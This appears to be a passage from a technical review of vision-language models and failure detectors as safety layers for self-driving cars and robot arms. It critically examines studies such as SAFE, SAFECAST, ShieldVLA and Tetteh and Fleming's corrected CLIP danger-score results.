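| Strategic driving intelligence | The VLM chooses a driving behaviour and controller settings | Different models, on board or in the cloud |
| Prompting and action interface | Builds the prompt and translates the answer | Prompt wording and answer format |
| Information processing and execution | Collects camera results, vehicle state and spoken requests, then checks and carries out the VLM's choice | The information given to the model and the ways of carrying out its answer |
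| Autonomous driving | Detects objects, plans paths and controls the car | Conventional or learned driving software |
| Hardware | Sensors, computer, steering, throttle and brakes | Different vehicles and sensor sets |

The car sent a request to GPT-4 in the cloud every three seconds, while the other levels exchanged data at least ten times a second. Zhou and colleagues drove it on a closed test track and in a car park in Indiana. In one trial on a clear day, a passenger complained that the traffic was too slow, and the VLM chose to overtake. On a snowy road with poor visibility, a passenger asked the car to drive safely, and the VLM chose gentler throttle and brake settings. The VLM could choose only from paths that the conventional software offered, and the execution level kept the controller settings within a safe range.

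The researchers timed eight software modules between the VLM and the driving software. None took more than 18 milliseconds, although recognising a spoken command took about 168 milliseconds from start to finish. Seven modules produced the correct output every time, and the speech module did so 92% of the time.

These figures show that the connecting software was fast and reliable, but they exclude the time GPT-4 took to answer, which is why the requests were spaced out. An output counted as correct if the module had processed its input properly. The study did not measure how often the VLM noticed a hazard or chose the right behaviour, so it provides a way to test this approach on a car but little evidence that the approach makes driving safer.

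### Slow models in commercial systems

Waymo's driving model is the clearest example in commercial service. It combines a fast component, which merges camera, lidar and radar data, with a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's path. The full model is too large for a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models with the same structure to run on board. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive alone. They provide hints in unusual situations, such as when a police officer directs traffic by hand after a collision.

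Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the need for the fast component with the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car. "Milliseconds really matter," he said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Other companies describe similar designs:

- PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, pairs a fast driving network with a fine-tuned VLM. The VLM helps in situations outside the system's normal operating conditions, such as an unexpected road closure or unfamiliar debris.
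- Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, has a slow model that gives guidance about the scene but does not control the vehicle or output a path. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, that guidance can make the car drive more cautiously, avoid overtaking or give way.

These descriptions come largely from the companies and do not separate the VLM's effect on safety from that of the rest of the system. Waymo's safety record, for instance, also reflects its lidar, radar, detailed maps and years of testing. Waymo and PlusAI fine-tune their models, so their examples support running a slow model beside a fast one, but not keeping the slow model frozen.

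Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale, but this is one company's judgement of a rival approach rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

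### When the model and the controller disagree

If the controller finds a clear path and the VLM reports danger, the car needs a rule for which one to follow. Runwal and colleagues give the VLM priority, so a car could respond to the burning vehicle. But hazards are much rarer on ordinary roads than in hazard perception clips. If one window in 1,000 contained a hazard and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 600 false alarms for every genuine one. The controller would nearly always be right in these disagreements, and a needless stop in fast traffic could itself cause a crash.

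Chen and Chandra let the VLM only add caution, so the system never has to choose between the VLM and the controller. A false alarm then makes the robot's path slightly longer, and a missed hazard leaves the robot with its normal collision avoidance. This rule is sensible for a slow robot passing people in a warehouse, but less useful when the correct response is a different action. Near a burning vehicle, for example, the safest choice may be to turn around, but a lower α would only make the car pass more slowly or leave more room.

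VLM-CASE gives the VLM more power because its labels can loosen the controller's limits as well as tighten them. A wrong "dry" label on snow lets the car drive faster than a controller set permanently for snow would allow. Using the snow setting all the time would remove that risk, but the car would then drive slowly on dry roads too.

Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This protects against a VLM hint that would steer the car into something. It may not show whether the hint was right, since driving past the burning vehicle and turning around could both pass the check.

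A missed hazard weakens the case for an onboard VLM unless the car drives as carefully with the VLM as it would without it. If engineers allow higher speeds or shorter following distances because they expect the VLM to notice trouble, each miss becomes more dangerous. The best version of Runwal and colleagues' observer missed 15 of the 66 hazards, and each of those misses would have been more dangerous in a car driven this way.

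## The case for training the safety component on robot data

A VLM learns from captioned pictures, and hardly any show a particular robot arm about to drop a lid. Some researchers therefore think a general model prompted in words is the wrong safety component. They would train the component on the robot's own runs, labelled as safe or unsafe, or as successes or failures.

One way to use robot data for safety is to train the policy further under a safety constraint. Another is to leave the policy unchanged and train a small detector on its internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it computes an action.

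### Training the policy under safety constraints

SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the policy itself. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes its training as a constrained problem with a separate limit on each kind of safety cost. Zhang and colleagues first define safety predicates, which are conditions that software can check, such as whether the arm has hit something. They then put the robot in situations that elicit unsafe behaviour, turn the violations into costs, and evaluate the policy across many scenarios. The finished policy doesn't need a separate danger score, which removes the risk of one arriving late. However, this approach requires the seven billion parameters and 800,000 demonstrations that Tetteh and Fleming cite.

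SafeVLA is trained to respect safety limits, but as with other constrained training, nothing enforces them while the robot is working. *VLSA* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a layer that needs no training and applies explicit constraints to a VLA's actions at run time.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that training with penalties on expected cost often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot too cautious. It instead uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to define a safe region, the set of states from which a robot can still avoid an unsafe state if it acts as well as possible. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 12 metres to stop has already left the safe region, even though it has not hit anything. A network learns to estimate this region from images, and training favours reward inside the region and recovery near its edge.

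Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. These results support ShieldVLA's criticism of cost penalties, but they do not answer the objection in *VLSA*, because ShieldVLA's network also operates during training.

ShieldVLA also weakens the case against general models. Images rarely come with a safety label for every step, so ShieldVLA uses a VLM to score them against a written rubric. A general model prompted in words still judges what is dangerous, but it does so before deployment, as in DriveVLM-RL.

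### A detector that reads the policy's activations

Gu, Ju and colleagues leave the policy unchanged in *SAFE* (2025). At each step, their detector takes the activations from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. The detector has only one or two layers, trains in under a minute, and adds less than a millisecond to each step. Some other methods sample several actions from the policy and measure how much they differ. Sampling ten actions instead of one made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

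In the version called SAFE-MLP, a small network g turns the activations e at each step into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

score at step t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

If the output is 0.1 for 50 steps and then 0.9 for ten, the score climbs to 5 and then quickly to 14. The score also rises during successful runs, so the alarm threshold has to change with time. Gu and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs.

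Training requires only one label per run, success or failure. Nobody has to mark when the run went wrong, which reduces the labelling work, but the detector learns to give failed runs high scores from the first step. In one simulated test, it flagged 40% of the failures after a single step. An alarm that early cannot be a response to a slip or a missed grasp. The detector was more likely responding to a starting position or a plan that tends to fail, which is a good reason to refuse a task but is different from detecting a hazard as it develops.

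Gu and colleagues tested the detector on three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On a real Franka arm, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a knife on a plate and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, for 780 runs in total. In each test, they kept some tasks out of the detector's training to check whether it could recognise failure in tasks it had not seen.

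They report ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An ROC-AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, simulated | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0 reimplementation, a second simulator | 89.5 | 84.8 |
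| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

The simulated results support the idea that failures look similar inside the policy across tasks, but the results on the real arm support it much less. On new tasks, the detector put about 64 in every 100 pairs of runs in the right order, compared with 60.3 for the best of the other detectors Gu and colleagues tried on the arm. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. On new tasks in three of the five settings, false alarms also exceeded the rate that the conformal threshold was supposed to guarantee.

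Task failure also differs from danger. SAFE would learn to flag a robot that misses a cup and freezes, even though it failed safely, and to pass one that swings a knife past someone's hand before putting it on the plate, because it completed the task. SafeVLA's costs are closer to the danger that a frozen VLM is supposed to assess, but someone must first define each kind of harm.

### Adding changed scenes and reworded instructions

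A detector trained only on tidy tables may misread a cluttered one. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training and calibrating SAFE on a wider range of runs. They add distractor objects, clutter and new backgrounds, or reword the instruction. For example, "Pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" becomes "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". Some of the real-robot instructions also include a negation. The policy then repeats the task under the new conditions, so the added data show how it behaves there.

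The researchers tested π0 and π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, in runs that included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They used 148 real runs per policy to train and calibrate the detectors. For each detector they report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of failures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

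The table gives the average over a range of alarm thresholds.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, changed runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST, changed runs in training and calibration | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

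The changed runs helped in every column. But on the real arm with π0, every detector scored worse than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule is useless as an alarm because it would stop every run. It scores well because about 58% of the test runs failed, which gives it a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1.

A more practical test uses a strict threshold, meant to raise false alarms in no more than 10% of successful runs. At that threshold, on the real arm with π0, SAFE's F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. If their alarms were right at least as often as random ones, SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.69 at the same setting, so it caught at least half of the failures.

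Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that ROC-AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm. They calculate it from the thresholds they tried, which may cover only part of the curve. The figures therefore cannot be compared with those for SAFE above, and a value below 0.5 does not show that a detector is worse than guessing.

In further simulations, the researchers added more variety through changes in lighting and table texture and through passive and negated instructions. Pooling these generally produced worse detectors than using only distractor objects and simple paraphrases. When the researchers told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, its success rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. The policy often seems to have ignored the "except" and carried out the familiar task. Policies trained on robot data can therefore misinterpret instructions too, so moving away from a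 prompted VLM does not remove the problem of wording.

### Why a good ranking can still make a bad alarm

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each image condition, and recorded the activations of one layer at every step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. To distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from the others, they fitted a logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1.

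Within the failed episodes, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that about 97% of the time it scored a step from the last 15 or so before a failure higher than a step from outside that window. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, about chance.

Yet when Mahato and Ren used the same probe as an alarm, it went off 3.32 times per episode with a clean, uncovered image. OpenVLA failed in 43 of its 100 clean episodes, so some of those alarms may have been correct. But one correct alarm per failure would account for only 0.43 of the 3.32 alarms per episode.

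The two results are compatible because safe steps vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and 16 of them fall in the window before a failure. A detector that flags 90% of those 16 and only 5% of the other 484 ranks steps very well, but it flags about 14 steps correctly and 24 wrongly. In an episode of the same length without a failure, it flags 25 steps, all wrongly. AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one dangerous step with one safe step at a time, however rare the dangerous ones are. AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.352 for this probe.

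Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in clean episodes, so 5% of clean steps exceeded it. Their figures imply that a clean episode lasted about 380 steps, about 19 of them over the threshold. The alarm needed two high scores in a row and stayed silent for five steps after each warning, which reduced the 19 steps to 3.32 alarms per episode. Getting down to one alarm in ten episodes would require a reduction by a factor of about 33. A higher threshold could achieve that, but it would also miss more failures, and Mahato and Ren did not measure how many.

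The probe's AUROC also fell when the robot responded to its warnings. It was 0.972 when the robot ignored them, 0.815 when the robot sent a dummy action during each warning, and 0.740 when it repeated its last action. Both responses led the robot into states it would not otherwise have reached, and the probe had not been trained on those states.

Even 0.972 is probably too high. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on episodes with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could partly have recognised familiar episodes. They acknowledge this and claim only that the activations contain information linked to failure, not that the probe can predict failure in a new episode. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC was 0.689. The failure times also came from automatic rules that nobody had checked by hand.

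### Different policies fail in different ways

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares monitors that read only the commands a policy sends to the motors, so they need no access to its activations. One counts how often a command reverses direction, another measures jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a third counts commands that exceed a speed limit.

Of the three policies, VQ-BeT picks each movement from a learned set of discrete ones, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into a smooth movement, and ACT produces movements in continuous chunks. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block across a flat surface in simulation, while ACT controlled a simulated pair of arms with 14 joints. The table shows each monitor's AUROC, which measures how well it separated failed episodes from successful ones.

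| Monitor | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Direction reversals were a useful sign of failure for all three policies, probably because a policy that keeps changing direction is not making progress. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT, whose movements can jump from one discrete choice to the next. Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in VLA deployment code, but for ACT they detected failure no better than guessing. ACT usually failed by making smooth, ordinary movements that did not accomplish the task. Speed limits are still worth keeping because they can reduce the force of a collision, but these results are a reason not to use speed to detect failure.

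The comparison has limits too. ACT did a different task from the others, so its scores could reflect the task as well as the policy. Gupta tested neither OpenVLA nor π0, and used no real robot. The scores also summarise whole episodes, including the part after the robot had gone wrong, so they do not show that any of these monitors would have warned in time.

The finding complicates learning safety from robot data, because an engineer who updates a policy may need to collect failures again. These monitors need no training, but Gupta still needed labelled failures from each policy to find out which monitors worked. Activation detectors are tied even more closely to one policy. In their second simulator, Gu and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each of two robots, because the robots used different versions of the policy with different activations. A VLM that uses only camera images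 avoids this problem, since it gives the same image the same score whichever policy is driving.

### Where the failures come from

A robot arm can miss a cup 30 times in an afternoon without hurting anyone, but failures are harder to collect safely on a vehicle. Gu and colleagues used 30 failures for each task. The Ford van in Madison failed in 25% of its stop-sign trials with DriveVLM-RL, so collecting that many would take about 120 runs, some with a pedestrian near the crossing. A better policy would need even more runs. If it failed once in 1,000 runs, collecting 30 failures would take about 30,000 runs.

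Constrained training has a similar problem. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that methods that learn by trial and error need a lot of experience and try unsafe actions to get it. It proposes a world model that predicts an action's consequences as video, along with their safety cost, so that the policy can learn from imagined accidents. Scarce accident data is still a problem, because a world model that has seen few real accidents may predict them badly.

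Defenders of activation detectors answer that simulated runs can supply many of the failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested this by training a detector for π0 entirely in simulation, where they had a pool of 539 training runs. They used real runs with changed scenes and instructions only to set its threshold. The real calibration pool contained 30 such runs, nine of them successes. On the real arm, this detector had an F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs.

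So training on simulated failures worked somewhat better than training on a small number of real ones, and it avoided most of the runs on the real arm. Training π0's detector on real runs took 76 of them. But 0.523 is still well below the 0.73 you would get for π0 on the real arm by always predicting failure, so the detector is not good enough to rely on. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well SAFE transfers from simulation to reality or from one robot to another.

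Training on changed scenes has a similar limit. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that their detector may perform worse when the robot encounters a change unlike any in its training data. Someone has to think of the plush toy or the black tablecloth in advance, just as DriveVLM-RL's designers had to list their eleven classes of hazard.

This approach is therefore most convincing for robot arms that do a known set of tasks, where failures do little damage and the policy rarely changes. The best hardware evidence for it is SAFE's score of 86.8 on familiar tasks with the Franka arm. It is least convincing for vehicles, because the failures that matter most are too dangerous to collect. A frozen VLM needs no recorded failures, which is an advantage for vehicles if its score does rise before a collision.

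## Does the frozen model's score warn of collisions?

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming illustrated their claim of advance warning with one run in which CLIP's danger score rose several steps before the car touched a barrier. In September, they looked for the same rise in 360 episodes and did not find it. Their September paper tests the same method and reverses the main claim, so it is in effect a correction, although they did not label it as one or cite the June paper.

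### The lead-time test

The test used FormulaOne-L2, the racing simulator's most crowded level, which has 200 barriers on a walled track. Two groups of policies, one trained with CLIP's signals and one without, each drove 180 episodes, and the researchers compared CLIP's scores with the moments of contact. A step when the car was touching nothing counted as positive if contact followed within the next K steps, and as negative if the car stayed clear for that long. K took six values from 1 to 40, and at 25 steps a second the longest horizon is 1.6 seconds.

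Tetteh and Fleming then calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a positive step has a higher score than a negative one. Suppose the danger score is 0.62 and 0.63 on two positive steps (those before contact), and 0.61 and 0.64 on two negative steps. The positive step has the higher score in two of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

They tested four signals: the danger score, the safe score, the margin between them, and the confidence gate, which is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the margin moves away from a chosen centre. They repeated each calculation after standardising the values within each episode, so that an episode with unusually high scores throughout could not distort the result. Four signals, two groups of policies, six horizons and two versions of each value (raw and standardised) give 96 AUCs.

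| Signal | AUC, raw values | AUC, standardised within episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger score | 0.199 to 0.452 | 0.348 to 0.462 |
| Safe score | 0.149 to 0.398 | 0.322 to 0.465 |
| Margin | 0.173 to 0.320 | 0.356 to 0.493 |
| Confidence gate | 0.172 to 0.320 | 0.371 to 0.497 |
| Steps since the episode began | 0.512 to 0.614 | 0.512 to 0.614 |

All 96 AUCs for CLIP's signals lie between 0.149 and 0.497. An AUC below 0.5 means that the signal was usually lower before contact than at other times. Where the danger score's AUC was 0.199, the score was lower before contact in about 80% of pairs of one moment before contact and one from another time. An alarm triggered by high scores would therefore have gone off less often just before a collision than during ordinary driving. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better than any of CLIP's signals.

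For the safe score and the margin, an AUC below 0.5 can also count as a warning, because a designer would want both to fall before a collision, and both did. The margin's lowest standardised AUC, 0.356, becomes 0.644 when reversed, which is better than the step counter. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that low values sometimes preceded contact. But the test they had set in advance was an AUC of at least 0.60 from the standardised gate at 20 or 40 steps. Even when reversed, the gate's AUC was at most 0.519 for the policies trained with CLIP and 0.581 for the others.

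That criterion does not cover the margin, so a falling margin might still contain some information. But the danger score fell before contact too, so those frames matched all the sentences less well, including the ones about crashing. The danger score also had nearly the same correlation with cost 10 steps earlier as with cost 20 steps later, staying between −0.359 and −0.349 for the policies trained without CLIP. If the score responded to an approaching barrier, the correlation should change around contact. Anyone who wants to use a falling margin as an alarm would have to choose that direction beforehand and test it on new episodes.

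The danger score also varies little. Over 179,672 steps, its average was 0.6257, its standard deviation was 0.0065 and its lowest value was 0.594. The June frame with a barrel directly in the car's path scored 0.634, only 1.3 standard deviations above that average. The June paper gave typical scores of about 0.48 for safe stretches and 0.63 for unsafe ones, a gap that would make a useful alarm, but no step in the September set scored close to 0.48.

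### Why the multiplier could not pass on a warning

In June, the main route for the supposed warning was the Lagrange multiplier, the price that the learner puts on unsafe contact. After each epoch, or round of training, the learner calculates

update signal = (J_C − d) + η₂ × (mean danger score − τ)

and tends to raise the multiplier if the result is positive and lower it if the result is negative. The first part is the usual gap between the measured cost and the budget. In the second part, τ is a reference level of 0.5, and η₂ is a weight, usually 0.01.

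Averaging the scores discards their order. In a 1,000-step episode with one collision, a perfect detector that outputs 1 during the 25 steps before the collision and 0 otherwise averages 0.025. A useless detector that outputs 1 only during the 25 steps after the collision has the same average, so the multiplier receives the same number from both. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a better VLM would not solve this, because averaging removes the timing information.

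The added term is also tiny. When training settles with the multiplier above zero, the update signal is zero:

(J_C − d) + η₂ × (mean danger score − τ) = 0

Solving for the cost gives the budget that the learner actually works towards:

J_C = d + η₂ × (τ − mean danger score)

On FormulaOne-L2 the mean danger score was 0.624, so the new budget is 25 + 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624), or 24.9988. The CLIP score lowered the budget by about 0.0012 cost units, equivalent to one step of contact in roughly 800 episodes. With these settings, no image could have shifted the budget by more than 0.005, because the score lies between 0 and 1.

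Because Adam rescales the updates, even a small term could matter if it changed an update from negative to positive. Tetteh and Fleming examined the logs of 189 training runs, 8,572 epochs in total. The CLIP term never reversed the sign of a cost gap, whose median size was 15.2. It determined the sign in only four epochs, when the cost exactly equalled the budget. When they replayed the updates without the term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. For comparison, its average at the end of training was 1.26 in the FormulaOne-L2 runs that used the term without the gate.

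In the September analysis, the average multipliers with and without the CLIP term differed by at most 0.029 over the first 39 epochs, and which one was higher varied from run to run. The June paper had included a chart in which the multiplier appeared to rise faster with the term. It attributed the difference to the term because it assumed both learners received identical costs. But each policy causes its own collisions, so the costs of two training runs soon differ even if the runs start with the same settings.

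The final costs were 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it. The June paper called this a small, consistent improvement. A permutation test in September gave a p-value of 0.50, meaning that randomly reassigning the runs would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction half the time.

### Catastrophe rates in the September tests

CLIP could still affect the policy through the reward. At every step, the learner receives a bonus of 0.1 times the confidence gate times the safe score. Unlike the average that goes to the multiplier, this bonus reflects the score at each step. It might improve driving even if the score gives no early warning.

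Tetteh and Fleming compared policies trained with and without CLIP in two other simulators. MetaDrive, the traffic simulator, has Easy, Medium and Hard settings, each with more traffic and a larger map than the one before. In Bullet Safety-Gym, a small car has to reach a goal without touching puddles or a moving box. The table shows the catastrophe rate, which is the share of episodes with a cost above 100.

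| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling whole training runs. This is the right approach because episodes from one policy tend to go well or badly together, so 50 episodes from the same policy are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Based on these intervals, CLIP reduced catastrophes on Hard and increased them on Easy, with no detectable change on Medium or Bullet.

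The Easy result is a serious warning, although it rests on only three runs per method. All three runs with CLIP did worse than their counterparts, but an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs. The researchers do not know why CLIP increased catastrophes there.

In June, by contrast, the catastrophe rate on Medium fell from 41% to 26%, the paper's strongest result outside the racing simulator, while the rate on Hard barely changed. Tetteh and Fleming explained that merging traffic on Medium gave CLIP several steps of warning, and that vehicles on Hard cut in too quickly. The September results contradict both parts of that explanation, since the rate improved on Hard but not on Medium.

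The September tests used newly trained policies, ran more episodes per policy, kept the traffic fixed, and started a new simulator for every episode. The earlier tests had generated new traffic each time and reused one simulator, which carried over information between episodes. Because these all changed at once, it is impossible to tell which change removed the improvement on Medium.

### Other explanations for the improvement on Hard

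Some of the policies on Hard may have avoided cost by barely moving. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. The average return improved from −653 to −468, but this is weak evidence of better driving, because a car that stayed near its starting point could beat both averages.

These passive episodes came mainly from two of the ten training runs with CLIP. Leaving out those two runs, whichever they were, would raise the catastrophe rate with CLIP to at most about 22%, still well below 31.6%, so their inactivity cannot explain the whole difference. Inactivity could explain more of it if the other eight runs were also too cautious, and at least 43 of the 143 passive episodes must have come from those eight.

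Results also varied when the researchers repeated the training. They trained a second set of policies to test another gate setting, but the setting never took effect in MetaDrive, so they accidentally replicated the original experiment. The second set had a catastrophe rate of 27.6% on Hard, compared with 19.4% for the first. On the four training seeds that both sets used, the rates differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement attributed to CLIP.

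Across all 15 runs with CLIP, the rate on Hard was 22.1%, 9.5 points below the rate without CLIP. On Easy, the second set's rate was 25.2%, again higher than the 14.0% without CLIP. The replication supports the direction of both effects but leaves their size uncertain.

Even if the improvement on Hard is real, it probably does not come from recognising danger in particular frames. The multiplier term was negligible, and in sample videos from Hard the gate was almost fully open, with a median between 0.90 and 0.98. The safe score also changes little, so the policy received a bonus of about 0.06 at nearly every step. If an episode ends when the car completes its route, this bonus could reward slow driving, because the policy collects more of it in a longer episode. Tetteh and Fleming did not test the bonus separately from the gate. Comparing CLIP with a constant bonus of the same size would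 show whether the images matter.

### Test scenarios from the training pool

MetaDrive drew the June paper's training scenarios from a pool that included the test scenarios. The paper described the test scenarios as held out, meaning that the policies had not trained on them.

MetaDrive turns a requested seed into a scenario number by dividing it by the size of the scenario pool and taking the remainder. Tetteh and Fleming noticed that with a pool of 100, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19, all of which were available in training. They increased the pool to 10,000 to fix this. But dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero, so the test seeds still became scenarios 0 to 19, which were still in the pool.

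The larger pool made it less likely that a policy had seen a particular test scenario in training. A training run of a million steps contains at least 1,000 episodes, so if the simulator sampled evenly from 10,000 scenarios, each test scenario had at least about a 10% chance of appearing. The researchers did not record which scenarios appeared, so they cannot measure the actual overlap. The June paper lists a pool of 10,000 scenarios for its result on Medium, but the September paper lists 100 for the same result.

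The September tests have the same overlap, but Tetteh and Fleming now describe them as tests on familiar scenarios. The improvement on Hard is therefore not evidence that a policy would cope with a new road layout in the simulator, let alone a real road.

### Racing policies that hardly moved

In June, Tetteh and Fleming presented FormulaOne-L2 as their main success. Their full method had an average return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, which they described as the only combination of substantial return and a cost within budget. However, nearly all of that return came from the CLIP bonus.

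In the version without the gate, a bonus of 0.1 times a safe score of about 0.635 adds up to 63.5 over 1,000 steps. The logged return was 63.8, so only about 0.3 came from driving. When the researchers tested the full method without the bonus, its return was 0.06. An appendix to the June paper had already listed a return of 0.07 for the full method in test episodes, slightly below the 0.10 of a learner that did not use CLIP.

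In 1,000 test episodes in September, none of the policies from 20 training runs completed the first of the track's seven stages. The methods whose cars travelled furthest usually had the highest costs. Across six methods, the correlation between average distance and average cost was 0.978, although much of this comes from two methods whose cars travelled much further than the rest. A low cost on this track may therefore mean only that the car travelled too little to reach the barriers.

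Whether the full method's catastrophe rate of 8.0% looks better or worse also depends on the comparison. Learners without CLIP had a rate of 2.5% with matching optimisation settings and 18.3% with different ones. The matching learner is the fairer comparison, but it had only two training runs. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably conclude that the racing results are not reliable evidence about safety.

The lack of progress also limits the lead-time test, which used the same track. A car that barely gets going may touch a barrier slowly or scrape along a wall, and the frames before contact may look quite different from those of a car approaching at racing speed. CLIP gave no warning in the episodes tested, but a policy that could complete the track would produce different ones.

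### A dashboard view or a view from above

The two papers give different descriptions of the images that CLIP received in MetaDrive. According to the June paper, the images came from a front-facing dashboard camera, although an appendix describes a first-person view with a top-down inset. According to the September paper, CLIP received a top-down image of 256 by 256 pixels.

This difference affects how to interpret the June results. Tetteh and Fleming attributed the poor result on Easy to the front-facing camera, which they said rarely captured an imminent collision until impact. If CLIP was already receiving top-down images in June, that explanation cannot be right. If the researchers changed the view between the papers, the two sets of results come from different experiments. The September paper does not make clear which of these happened.

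A top-down image can show a car hidden behind a lorry, and it can show the gap between two vehicles directly. A dashboard camera cannot see the hidden car, and the gap has to be estimated from perspective. But CLIP's training data probably contained many more photographs taken from the ground than top-down drawings of traffic. Its score could therefore be better or worse with a real camera, and the MetaDrive results do not show which.

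To keep the overhead view on a real car, engineers would have to reconstruct it in software. Huang and colleagues did this for their van with a single camera, but the vehicles on their maps barely overlapped the true ones. The maps also covered a square only 20 metres across, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in 1.4 seconds. A danger score based on such a map would rely on misplaced vehicles and a very short view of the road. Engineers could avoid these problems by using CLIP only in training, where the simulator can supply the overhead image.

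### Independent tests of hazard detection

There is evidence from real cameras on a simpler question, whether a frozen model can recognise a hazardous scene at all. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) applied CLIP to 2,000 road images from the public driving dataset BDD100K. He compared each image with six sentences about hazards, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five about ordinary scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score was the image's highest similarity to any hazard sentence minus its highest similarity to any ordinary one, and a positive score counted as a hazard.

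The images with the highest scores showed dense traffic, nearby road users or obstructions, while those with the lowest scores mostly showed open roads. This suggests that CLIP can distinguish a busy road from a quiet one in real photographs. But most drives on busy roads do not end in a collision, and a cyclist in the lane may be in no danger. Richards had no hazard labels to compare the scores with, so he could not measure their accuracy.

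Instead, he tested whether the verdict stayed the same when he degraded the images in seven ways, each at five strengths. On average, the verdict changed in 14.4% of cases, with 9.6% going from hazard to no hazard and 4.8% going the other way. Motion blur had the largest effect, removing the hazard verdict in 20.1% of cases and adding one in 4.2%. This is worrying for a warning system because a camera is most likely to blur when the vehicle is moving or turning fast. Covering part of the image added a hazard verdict in 15.3% of cases and removed one in 2.5%.

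VLMs are known to overestimate danger. Richards cites a 2025 study by Choi, Lee and Song as evidence that they can overreact in ambiguous situations. The onboard observer that Runwal and colleagues tested also overestimated danger. Even its best version caught 77% of hazards but raised false alarms in 47% of normal video windows, so an alarm less than doubled the odds of a real hazard.

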